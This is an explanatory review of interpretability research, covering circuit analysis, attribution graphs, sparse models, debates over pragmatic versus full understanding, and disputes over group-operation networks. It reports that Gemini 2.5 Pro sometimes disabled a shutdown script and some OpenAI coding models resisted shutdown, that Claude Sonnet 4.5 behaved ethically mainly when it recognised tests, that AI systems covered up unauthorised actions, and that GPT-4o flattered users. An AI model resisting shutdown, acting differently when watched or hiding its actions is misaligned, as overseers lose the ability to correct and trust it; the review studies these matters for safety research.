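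The network was small enough to test every circuit. The researchers found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. These circuits had an average of 535.8 valid logic-gate interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The researchers also worked in reverse, starting with two algorithms and looking for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched perfectly, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

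These numbers make the disagreement look larger than it is. The network has only 18 connections, so the 85 circuits overlap heavily, and two explanations count as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons carry out the same algorithm. XOR also has only four input combinations, so there are few cases in which an explanation could fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates.

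By contrast, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one. A search of the last few layers of a larger network, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, found 3,209 valid circuits. Language models are much larger but also perform many more tasks, so we can't tell from these results how many explanations would fit one.

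Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because several may be equally small, and one extra node is a poor reason to reject a circuit that implements a completely different algorithm. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that account for every part of the network, including the parts an explanation leaves out.

They also discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. This is reasonable when all the surviving explanations make the same predictions about the cases that matter. It is less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether a model will behave well in a new situation, because explanations that agree on every test so far could disagree there. Whether that risk is acceptable depends partly on how complete an understanding researchers need.

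### Attribution graphs and their error terms

In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs, which trace the answer to a single prompt through latents instead of attention heads. To build a graph, they replace the model's MLPs with transcoders and draw an edge wherever one latent directly strengthens or weakens another. Transcoders don't match MLPs perfectly, so the graph also includes error terms for the difference.

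Suppose an MLP adds 10 to the logit for "Rome", and the transcoder's latents account for 7 of that. An error term supplies the other 3. The graph reproduces the model's answer exactly, but only because the researchers added whatever was missing, so the match isn't evidence of faithfulness. The graph also has no edges leading into the error term, so nobody can use it to trace what caused the error. If the important step happened in that missing part, the graph shows only that something unexplained affected the answer.

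One useful measure of a graph is therefore the share of influence that passes through latents instead of error terms. The main check is to suppress or strengthen a latent in the original model and see whether later latents and the answer change as the graph predicts. Researchers confirmed Claude's rhyme planning this way. Such tests can confirm a pathway in the graph, but they can't rule out that an important one is missing.

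Attribution graphs also keep attention patterns fixed at their original values, so they show what information a head moved but not why it attended to one token rather than another. In the indirect-object circuit, the second step changes where the name movers attend, so an attribution graph would leave out much of the explanation.

### Models trained to have simpler circuits

Another approach is to train models that are easier to analyze. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each part connects to only a few others. This produces compact circuits that people can inspect. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) restrict neuron activity instead of connections. Each of their model's five layers has 8,192 MLP neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at each token.

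The model was trained on simple children's stories and intended as a testbed. Its neurons had an average automated interpretability score of 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a circuit of 11 neurons gave "eat" 95% of the probability that the full model gave it. One of the neurons represents hunger, and strongly reversing its activation made "eat" less likely and unrelated verbs more likely. Of 15 other prompts, 14 had circuits of at most 50 neurons that reached the same threshold, with a median size of 12 neurons.

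Those circuits are much smaller than comparable circuits in an ordinary model, but they explain less than the neuron counts suggest. Each covers one prompt, whereas the indirect-object circuit covers a whole class of sentences. At most 40 MLP neurons are active for each token, so the search starts with few candidates. The circuits also exclude attention heads, which still run. When Korznikov and colleagues removed the 11 neurons for "eat", the model still gave the word about a fifth of its original probability, so other neurons could partly replace them.

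Researchers can also use the testbed to compare methods for finding features, because each MLP output is a sum of known neuron directions. Transcoders recovered these directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.71, compared with 0.47 for SAEs, and they led in every variation the researchers tried. But a transcoder that keeps only its eight largest latents has almost the same structure as the MLP it imitates, so it could in principle copy that MLP exactly. It couldn't do this with the dense MLPs in most language models.

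Sparse models could be more than testbeds if developers were willing to use them. In these experiments, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required an MLP about 2.3 times as wide to predict text equally well. That increase may be acceptable, but the estimate comes from five-layer models trained on children's stories. A circuit in such a model also can't explain how an existing model like GPT-2 does the same task, since the two may use different algorithms.

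## Which goal progress is measured against

A small sparse model with circuits of a dozen neurons is an advance for researchers who want to understand a network completely, but it is little help to those deciding whether a leading model is safe to release. Researchers with different goals can therefore agree on all of an experiment's results and still disagree about whether it was progress.

An early version of this split appeared when Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, complained that inserting a leading SAE into a language model usually makes it predict text no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Leo Gao of OpenAI, first author of the TopK paper, basically agreed. Gao wanted to add a stricter test of understanding alongside reconstruction, which would measure whether people can write explanations that are necessary and sufficient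 for predicting when each latent is active. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was already more interested in what SAEs could do. Nanda thought that nobody knew how to evaluate an SAE's quality, but guessed that SAEs could be useful tools anyway.

### DeepMind's pragmatic programme

Nanda's team later made usefulness its policy. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that the team had stopped pursuing the near-complete reverse-engineering of networks. Its underlying aim is for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work, to go well. For a typical project, the team now works backwards from that aim:

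1. Choose a "North Star", a goal that would directly help, such as stopping future models from recognising that they are in a test.
2. Find a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that should show progress towards the goal.
3. Try the simplest methods first, including prompting, reading the model's written reasoning, linear probes and steering. Develop a new method only if these fall short.

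A proxy task is good if succeeding at it would make the researchers more confident that they are getting closer to the North Star. They don't think reducing SAE reconstruction error is a good proxy task, because they can't name a goal it tracks. They learned more from the negative results on probing and unlearning, since those experiments tested predictions about what SAEs were good for.

The third step can be done without looking inside the model. In one of the team's experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that it would be shut down before finishing them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested it was confused about whether finishing the problems or shutting down took priority. When the researchers added that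 shutdown came first, it always complied. Another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so confusion may not explain every case.

### Steering against evaluation awareness

The team's main example of useful interpretability comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and measured a misalignment rate of 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. A team led by Jack Lindsey tried to remove that recognition by steering. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, describes the method as taking the difference between activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracting it:

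v = activation on "you're in a test" − activation on "you are talking to a real user"

new activation = x − αv

Here α sets the steering strength. Subtracting the vector raised the measured misalignment rate to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this plain steering vector. Nanda and colleagues say that in 2024 they would have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept.

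Researchers got a result that mattered for a real release without needing to know how Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test, or even which layers contribute most. The example also shows why the team changed course when it did, since earlier models showed so little of this behaviour that researchers could only speculate about it.

The 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the vector may contain more than awareness of being tested. If it also contained something related to ethical behaviour, subtracting it could cause the misconduct that the test counted. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility but doubt that it happened here. One way to check would be to subtract the same vector in conversations that the model takes to be real. A similar rise in misconduct there would suggest that subtracting the vector does more than remove awareness of being tested.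 The vector could also represent "this scenario is fictional", much as Šekrst and Geld suggested for natural language autoencoders.

### The case for full understanding

Gao responded to the pragmatic turn by defending what supporters call ambitious mechanistic interpretability, which aims to fully understand how neural networks work. Gao, who was speaking personally and not for OpenAI, gave two main reasons.

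First, understanding helps separate hypotheses that predict the same behaviour. An honest model and one waiting for a chance to misbehave may give identical answers in every test. Gao compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing one value at a time, which can mislead the programmer over many experiments. A debugger shows the programmer several wrong assumptions at once.

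The second reason is that AGI will probably look very different from current models. Knowing why a safety method works may let someone foresee when it will stop working, which they can't do without that knowledge.

Gao also rejects the idea that this programme lacks feedback, and proposes two kinds of test:

- **Features:** write explanations of when features are active, use them to simulate the activations, and put the simulations into the model. Its performance should not get worse.
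- **Circuits:** apply causal scrubbing, or something stricter, to a proposed circuit. Again, performance should not get worse.

Every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest tests that Gao can think of. Losses that compound across layers could produce this result. If a model has 30 layers and each keeps 90% of the useful information when simulations replace its activations, only 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, remains at the end. A model with so little information may perform no better than one with none.

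Gao sees a score of zero as plenty of room to improve, but researchers can't use a test to compare two methods that both score zero. Gao accepts that researchers have to use weaker tests for now and tighten them as methods improve, so the ambitious programme relies on proxies too. Some of these weaker tests are informative, such as the experiment in which Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron with guesses based on its description, a small version of Gao's first test.

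Stricter tests also create an incentive problem, because a better circuit on a harder test can look no more impressive than an older circuit on an easier one. Gao thinks the field should reward rigour more, so that people keep moving to harder tests.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares the 2022 indirect-object circuit with circuits in OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers. The 2022 circuit has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or about 1,660 channels in total, and leaves the MLPs unexplained. In the weight-sparse transformers, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of roughly similar complexity, under a slightly stricter ablation test. Gao admits that the comparison is uneven because OpenAI trained those models to have simple circuits.

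The modernised InceptionV1, which has an ordinary architecture, is the first non-trivial network that Cammarata claims to mostly understand. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all broadly readable. On this view, researchers can study a network's neurons and circuits directly, without first training an SAE to untangle them. Even if that is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is only part of Gao's goal, which also requires knowing how the neurons work together.

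The two goals can lead to opposite verdicts on the same result.

| Result | If the goal is to make AI safer soon | If the goal is full understanding |
|---|---|---|
| A plain steering vector suppresses evaluation awareness | Clear progress | Little progress, since it doesn't explain how the model recognises tests |
| A tiny circuit explains one behaviour of a small sparse model | Little progress until it helps with a task that matters | Clear progress, if the circuit passes strict tests |
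| A new SAE has lower reconstruction error | No clear progress | Some progress, if people can also explain its latents |

### Whether full understanding is possible

One commenter on Gao's post argued that the goal is unattainable in any strong sense. If "full understanding" means that one person can answer any question about a model, no one can achieve it, because the model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Under a weaker definition, the person could look up the relevant details for each question. But being certain of an answer would still require all the detail, because the person would have to show that no other part of the model invalidates it.

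An even weaker version would require only good arguments, not certainty. The commenter was once more hopeful about this but now thinks self-repair makes it hard in practice. With backup heads like those in the indirect-object circuit, an explanation can look complete until someone removes the right part of the model. The commenter also wondered why anyone would call such a modest aim "ambitious".

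Nanda and colleagues similarly think networks have some prominent, readable structure and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Interpretability has succeeded with the readable structure but made little headway on the long tail. Larger SAEs also keep recovering concepts that smaller ones left in their reconstruction error, so the remaining error isn't just noise.

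These are good objections to promising complete understanding, but they don't show that deeper partial understanding is worthless. Researchers might need to understand only a small part of a model to find out whether a particular lie came from confusion or from a plan. Certifying that the model contains no deception anywhere would require ruling out hidden structure, which an explanation of 95% of the model wouldn't do. The commenter likes most of the research Gao recommends and wants it to continue, so the practical disagreement is mainly about how much of the field should do it.

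### Goodhart's law

Proxy tasks are subject to Goodhart's law, under which a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only recognises explicit admissions in a model's reasoning, such as "I should lie now". If 95 of the 100 lies in a benchmark come with such an admission, the detector catches 95% of them. But it may miss all of the lies that matter most, those told by a model that doesn't state its plans in its reasoning.

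They advise researchers to ask regularly how a proxy could diverge from the goal, to test on different data, and to replace proxies that no longer track the goal. This is sensible, but the hard part is noticing when a proxy has diverged. The North Star usually concerns future models, so nobody can check a proxy against it directly. A team that has spent a year raising its score on a proxy also has reasons not to look closely for flaws in it.

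In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined unlearning in public models whose developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity. The usual measure of success is lower accuracy on questions about the subject. Most of the methods they tested succeeded by this measure, but the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and individual neurons helped to show how.

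Goodhart's law applies to the ambitious programme's metrics too. Researchers optimised reconstruction error for most of 2024 and got better scores without clearly better latents, and circuit researchers could do the same with faithfulness. One advantage of proxy tasks is that researchers can use many of them. A technique that succeeds at several unrelated tasks is less likely to be exploiting the quirks of any one.

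### Intervention without understanding

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that the hybrid approach combines the disadvantages of pursuing understanding and pursuing better metrics. Researchers who work with a model's internals need extra computation, data and expertise, but have to compete with black-box methods that don't. Projects survive if they improve a metric, whether or not anyone learns how the model works. Over time, Yogesh argues, people come to recognise only metric improvements as progress. Yogesh would prefer researchers to commit either to understanding the model or to improving the metric.

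Nanda and colleagues anticipated part of this complaint. Their definition of a proxy task includes tests of understanding, such as auditing games, and falsifiable predictions derived from an explanation. A researcher can therefore pursue an explanation for its own sake, provided it leads to a test and has some link to the North Star.

Yet their own priorities partly confirm the worry. They think most safety-relevant contributions today are about methods, because facts about current models will seldom apply directly to future ones. They valued their study of how models represent familiar and unfamiliar people and places more as evidence that SAEs can aid discovery than for what it revealed about hallucination. A researcher who wanted to understand hallucination would value the findings about hallucination more.

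Yogesh's main example, natural language autoencoders, is less convincing. According to Yogesh, they fail on both counts because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a statement, and because the statement may describe thoughts the model never had. The first problem does weaken them as explanations. As for usefulness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they made an auditing agent several times more likely to succeed, although most of its attempts still failed.

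The second paper by Shone and Dunlap also suggests that the two kinds of progress can support each other. It claims that individual neurons are easier to interpret than most people thought, and tests this claim about understanding on practical tasks. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and effects generally detected harmful text better than keyword search or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labels. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The neurons needed no labels or extra training, and the same approach led to the discovery about unlearning, but a strict comparison with the best available detector would count the detection result as a loss.

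### The place of basic science

Another objection is that nobody can justify the most important research in advance. A commenter on the DeepMind announcement asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before working out the theory, and considering only plans that would pay off within ten years. The commenter thought that arguments about impact steer people away from the open-ended curiosity behind scientific breakthroughs. Bau (2025) made a related case in *In Defense of Curiosity*, at a workshop where the organisers had asked for an opinion on Nanda's post. Bau compared interpretability today to Murano, the Venetian glassmaking centre, during its transformation in the 17th century.

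Nanda and colleagues concede that breakthroughs may come disproportionately from curiosity-driven research, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it to do. But they expect that too many researchers already do it because they enjoy it, so they think the next person to choose a project should probably choose a practical one.

Nanda and colleagues still allow exploration, with limits. A researcher picks a promising setting and follows whatever seems interesting for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, then looks for a task that shows the findings are real. If there isn't one, the researcher can extend the period once, but should usually move on after that. Lindsey's group, which produced their favourite example, works more loosely. It uses objective tasks mainly as a final check and doesn't find them very helpful along the way. Nanda and colleagues call the group unusually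 successful at exploratory work, but doubt that most researchers could copy it.

History doesn't settle how much exploration a field needs, because Newton and Darwin are famous for curiosity that led to discoveries, and nobody keeps a list of the equally curious people whose work led nowhere. Exploration has produced useful results in interpretability, however. Researchers discovered induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence, while trying to understand how transformers work, and the discovery later helped others design better language models of a different kind. A two-week deadline might have prevented that work, although the result was more capable models, not safer ones. DeepMind's rules would also discourage studies of toy models and GPT-2 unless they came with a convincing goal and task. Much of what researchers know about superposition and circuits came from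 such studies.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

A year after DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team, the one most closely associated with the ambitious programme, also reported a shift. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, explains that the team had historically aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now focuses more on work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its two main practical areas are monitoring models for misaligned thoughts that they don't express and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.

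Black-box monitoring may be getting less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, developers will need monitors that read their activations.

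Another reason is that there are more and more incidents to investigate. AI systems, including Claude, have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time and which parts of the situation influenced it. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability.

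The team still does basic science. It studies model cognition and how models generalise from their training, partly to predict how future training will affect alignment. Its research now also includes descriptions of cognition at different levels of abstraction, so a finding no longer has to be part of a complete account built up from components.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about new needs, whereas DeepMind also cited disappointing results. The change at Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that full understanding is impossible, and better evidence that the people best placed to pursue it think other work is more urgent. The change also complicates DeepMind's advice to begin with the simplest method. Reading the model's reasoning was enough to explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown, but that works only while models write down what they are thinking. As models write down less of their thinking,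 methods that looked unnecessarily complicated in 2025 could become the simplest ones that work.

### Sceptics and defenders

Some critics doubt that mechanistic interpretability will achieve either goal. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that years of effort have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour, and blame a flawed assumption underlying the field. They contrast DeepMind's March 2025 decision to cut back on SAEs with an April essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

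Similar doubts predate the SAE results. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* says that pictures of what a network responds to are pretty but that hardly anyone in industry seems to use them, though it presents this as more an impression than an argument. *The limited upside of interpretability* makes a more theoretical objection, based on computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to run it. If an AGI's interaction with its environment is like this, studying its internal details won't allow robust predictions of its behaviour, and developers are better off testing it directly.

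The argument from irreducibility applies most strongly to exact predictions of everything a model will do. Researchers often want to know something much narrower, such as whether a model has recognised a test, and a process with no general shortcut can still have some predictable properties. The essay allows that coarse models could make robust predictions of limited scope.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) replies to several objections. One is that large networks are inherently too complicated to explain. Potts answers that they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on those. This comparison is a reason to be ambitious but not to expect a complete explanation, since biology has been very useful without a full account of even a single cell. Another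 objection is that interpretability never improves models. Potts responds with induction heads and several other cases, including a 2013 method for visualising image classifiers that helped its inventors build a better classifier.

Potts concedes the most on safety. In 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. People noticed this from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's later training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit or used one in the fix. Potts could not point to a safety success for interpretability, and would rely on extensive adversarial testing if personally responsible for judging a model's risks. Potts would still make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, because behavioural tests will eventually fail as situations become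 more adversarial.

Sonnet 4.5 came out the following month, and the steering experiment is close to the missing success story. A behavioural test had broken down, and researchers partly repaired it by changing the model's activations. But a sceptic of reverse-engineering could accept that result without changing their mind, because the repair only involved subtracting one vector.

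## Whether fast iteration leaves lasting knowledge

Between 2023 and 2026, interpretability researchers turned from neurons to SAEs, redesigned SAEs five times, and began returning to neurons. How much of what they learned will last depends on how closely the results rely on the techniques that produced them.

### Why techniques change so often

A small team can build a new variant and score it on existing measures without a large budget. Four of the five SAE redesigns changed little more than how the encoder selects active latents, and the R-lens changed only the rules of a calculation that the J-lens already performed. Lan and colleagues note that interpretability research needs fewer resources than many other fields and that much of it happens on open forums and chat servers.

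New kinds of model also change what people want to know. Sharkey and colleagues describe how early researchers built models simple enough to read, such as decision trees. As larger networks took over, researchers wanted to know why a network had made a particular decision, and developed methods for tracing decisions back to the input. After systems such as Inception and GPT-3 appeared, they began asking how a network solves a whole class of problems. Sometimes a new architecture leads to a new technique. Barez and colleagues recount how researchers began plotting the attention patterns in transformers, then disagreed over whether the plots explained anything.

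Researchers may also gain more from inventing a method than from checking one. Lan and colleagues argue that authors are under pressure to publish novel papers, while checking old ones brings little prestige or career benefit. This is plausible, but they don't measure it. The community isn't hostile to critics, though a warm reception helps most careers less than a publication does. When zroe1, in *zroe1's Shortform*, invited others to help replicate AI safety papers, one reply predicted that posts disputing a paper's findings would be warmly received.

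The growth of the literature is easier to measure. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted papers accepted by five leading AI conferences. The number labelled as mechanistic interpretability rose from 13 in 2023 to 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. The total for all topics rose from 12,121 to 19,800 over the same period, so the topic's share grew from about 0.1% to 0.5%.

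Their labels come from keywords, so they miss papers that use other terms. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched the Scopus database and found only 3 publications in 2022, 9 in 2023 and 23 in 2024. By contrast, *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for interpretability research, collected about 13,000 relevant papers and blog posts. The totals depend heavily on the definition, but both annual counts show rapid growth.

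*Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) warns that when a literature grows faster than people can synthesise it, papers become harder to find, put in context and replicate. Researchers could then overlook earlier results, but the growth of the literature doesn't explain why SAEs changed so quickly, because four of the five redesigns appeared in 2024, before the jump to 100 papers. Since papers often reach conferences months after they first appear online, some of that jump may result from the excitement about SAEs.

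Automated research could speed up turnover because AI agents can easily build and test variants, but systems like Mechanist are too recent to explain the changes of 2024 and 2025. They could also help researchers avoid needless novelty. Mechanist sorts its collection by what researchers studied, in which setting and with which method, because different groups often describe closely related mechanisms in different words. This could make it easier to notice when someone has already published a "new" result.

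### The argument that turnover is churn

A critic could put the case against the field like this:

1. Researchers replace their techniques quickly.
2. They often do so without reliable evidence that the new technique is better.
3. A finding stands or falls with the technique that produced it.
4. Fast turnover therefore leaves little lasting knowledge.

Techniques change quickly, but mostly in the variants of a few general approaches. Lan and colleagues expect activation patching, steering and circuit discovery to last, much as good programming practices outlast particular software tools. Barez and colleagues trace SAEs back to research on sparse coding in the 1990s. They also liken current work on circuits to attempts in the same decade to extract simple state machines from recurrent neural networks.

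The complaint about evidence is partly right, because many claimed improvements in SAEs are too small to distinguish from benchmark noise. But researchers had good reasons to use linear probes instead of SAEs when they had labels, and to stop trusting scores that a random model could match.

Findings and lessons about method can outlast the tools that produced them, so the argument is weakest where it claims that findings become obsolete along with techniques. Newer designs have replaced the SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained, but their finding that the model has a direction for Arabic script can be checked without an SAE, by training a probe on labelled text and steering with the direction it learns. Researchers also learned from early SAEs that an L1 penalty shrinks latent values, and this lesson led directly to the newer designs.

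Lessons about method can outlast the tools they were first applied to. Adebayo and colleagues used random controls on saliency maps in 2018, and Heap and colleagues applied the same idea to SAEs in 2025. Most people who now use random controls for SAEs have no interest in saliency maps.

Some findings become obsolete along with the tool that produced them. For example, the R-lens showed that the J-lens had caused part of the apparent delay before coherent content appears in a model's layers. A finding is vulnerable in this way when only one method supports it and nobody has another way to check it.

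### Findings that several methods support

Induction heads are among the most durable findings about language models. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the token that followed it more likely to come next. For example, if a text has mentioned "Ada Lovelace", an induction head makes "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada".

Researchers can recognise induction heads by their attention patterns on repeated sequences of random tokens. In small models, they can also trace the mechanism through the weights. Ablating the heads makes models worse at continuing repeated text. Wang, Variengien and colleagues also found induction heads in GPT-2, among the heads that detect the repeated name in the indirect-object task. None of this evidence relies on a dictionary of latents, so the failures of SAEs don't affect it.

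Broader claims about induction heads have less support. Much of the evidence that they account for most of what large models learn from a prompt is correlational. The proposed circuit for continuing a repeated sequence also failed Shi and colleagues' test of equivalence with the full model. The heads exist and contribute to the behaviour, but they don't fully explain it.

Several methods also support the claim that models represent many concepts as directions. Linear probes can read the positions of chess pieces, SAEs find directions for languages without any labels, and subtracting a direction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave differently in alignment tests. Probes and steering don't depend on SAEs, so the claim would still have support if researchers abandoned dictionary learning.

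Agreement between methods is most convincing when they would fail for different reasons. These methods all look for directions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. If a model stores a concept in some other way, every one of them could miss it or find only part of it. The evidence is strong that directions work for many concepts, but much weaker that everything a model represents is a direction.

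### Replication across models and training runs

A finding can also be real but apply only to one network. Universality is the hypothesis that different networks learn similar features and circuits when trained on similar tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) distinguishes two versions. Under strong universality, networks trained in similar ways all learn the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, they follow the same general principles but implement them in different and somewhat arbitrary ways.

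Image classifiers provide some of the better evidence for universality. Chughtai and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found curve detectors, implemented by similar circuits, in the early layers of many classifiers. SAE latents are a clear exception, since training on the same activations with a different random seed produces a different set of latents.

When an analysis fails on a new network, as the J-lens did on GPT-2, the original result may still hold, because trying a new network tests how widely the result applies. To test whether the result was real, researchers can repeat the analysis on the original network.

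Lan and colleagues describe a researcher who retested the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 with causal scrubbing, a stricter test. The circuit recovered only fractions of the original logit differences, a much weaker result than its original faithfulness score. The researcher reported this in a forum comment and was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Lan and colleagues also cite evidence that a circuit's behaviour can change with the format of the prompt, so a result may fail to replicate even on the same model.

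### The dispute over group operations

Small networks trained on group operations should be among the easiest to explain. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them. The main example here is the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. It has only one hidden layer, and mathematicians understand the task completely.

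Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for every possible answer. Clock arithmetic is also a group and makes a simpler example. On a 12-hour clock, the number k corresponds to a rotation by 30k degrees. To add 9 and 5, the network combines rotations of 270 and 150 degrees, which gives 420 degrees, the same as 60. It then scores each candidate answer c:

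score = 2 cos(60° − 30° × c)

The correct answer, 2 o'clock, scores 2, while 5 o'clock scores 0 and 8 o'clock scores −2. The network represents each number as a point on a circle, which requires two directions instead of one.

The network that the researchers studied most closely, which handled rearrangements of five objects, used two kinds of matrix. One is a single number, +1 or −1, that records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. The other is a four-by-four matrix. Together these predicted 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores. When the researchers removed the product of the larger matrices from the hidden layer, the prediction loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from random guessing.

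Chughtai and colleagues tested networks with two architectures on seven groups and found the same general algorithm each time. But when they trained 50 networks on the five-object task from different random starts, the networks varied in which kinds of matrix they learned and how many. The researchers concluded that the evidence supports weak universality and contradicts the strong version.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on the same task and came to a very different conclusion. They noticed that the inputs to almost every neuron took only a few distinct values. On their account, a typical neuron checks one fact about where an object ends up. Suppose it checks whether the object in position 5 ends up in position 1. It receives one input from each rearrangement:

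| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input if the first rearrangement moves the object from position 5 to this position | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Input if the second rearrangement moves the object in this position to position 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If the two positions match, the object ends up in position 1 and the inputs cancel. If the first rearrangement moves the object to position 3 but the second fills position 1 from position 2, the inputs are 0 and 2, so the neuron activates, which is evidence that the object ended up somewhere else. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so the network needs other neurons with the signs reversed to cover those cases.

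There are 25 such facts, one for each pair of positions, and together they identify any rearrangement. The rearrangements that share one of these facts form a set called a coset. Stander and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network, and believed they had reverse-engineered the network completely.

### What survived the dispute

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the two accounts describe different aspects of the same structure. An example with three objects illustrates how. Each object is assigned one of three arrows of equal length, drawn in a plane 120 degrees apart. Every rearrangement of the objects then corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the plane that moves the arrows in the same way.

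Each rotation or reflection is a matrix, as in the account by Chughtai and colleagues, but these matrices only move the arrows onto one another. All the rearrangements that send a given arrow to the same place form a coset, and any neuron that measures where that arrow went has the same input for all of them. Five objects correspond to five evenly spaced arrows in four dimensions. A complete circuit then needs a neuron for every pair of arrows, or 25 neurons.

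This also explained why the networks in the 2023 experiments learned one kind of four-by-four matrix much more often than another, though they could have used either. The smallest suitable set has 5 arrows for the common kind and 10 for the rare kind, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common kind and 100 for the rare kind.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and confirmed both earlier observations in all of them. Each neuron used a single kind of matrix, and its inputs were nearly constant on cosets. But the earlier claims of a complete explanation turned out to be wrong. Chughtai and colleagues had not worked out how ReLU neurons multiply matrices. The account by Stander and colleagues allowed many possible values for the neurons' inputs and outputs, including some that would make the network perform badly.

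Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by trying to turn them into proofs. Their program uses an explanation to build an idealised version of the network, then calculates how far the real network could differ from it. Suppose the correct answer leads by 5 in the idealised network. If the differences could reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right, but if they could reduce it by 6, the program can't guarantee that. A good explanation should give a strong guarantee in less time than it takes to run the network on all 14,400 pairs.

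Running every pair took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed that the networks were 100% accurate. The explanation based on arrows took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%, with guarantees close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the others. Many of the networks with a 0% guarantee turned out not to fit the explanation, so Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained. The coset explanation guaranteed 0% for every network. It may still be correct, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues' choices may have been too pessimistic.

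They also repeated the interventions that had seemed to support the coset explanation, this time on a network that it could not fit. The results pointed in the same direction as before. The original experiments were therefore only weak evidence for the explanation, because they could have given similar results even if it were wrong.

Lan and colleagues blame the dispute on inconsistent methods and present it as a reason to audit interpretability research. The results from Wu and colleagues suggest the simpler explanation that both groups described individual neurons correctly but did not work out how they combine. A shared checklist would not have shown them how the neurons combine, but a stricter test of completeness could have shown that something was missing.

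The critic is partly right about this case. Two peer-reviewed papers gave incomplete explanations of a tiny network, and 20 months passed between the first paper and the one that reconciled them. But nobody had to discard the main observations, and later researchers have built on them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) extends the idea of cosets to clock arithmetic, where networks often use approximate cosets instead of exact ones, and argues that the same structure underlies both tasks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies mathematically what such networks learn when they see every possible pair during training.

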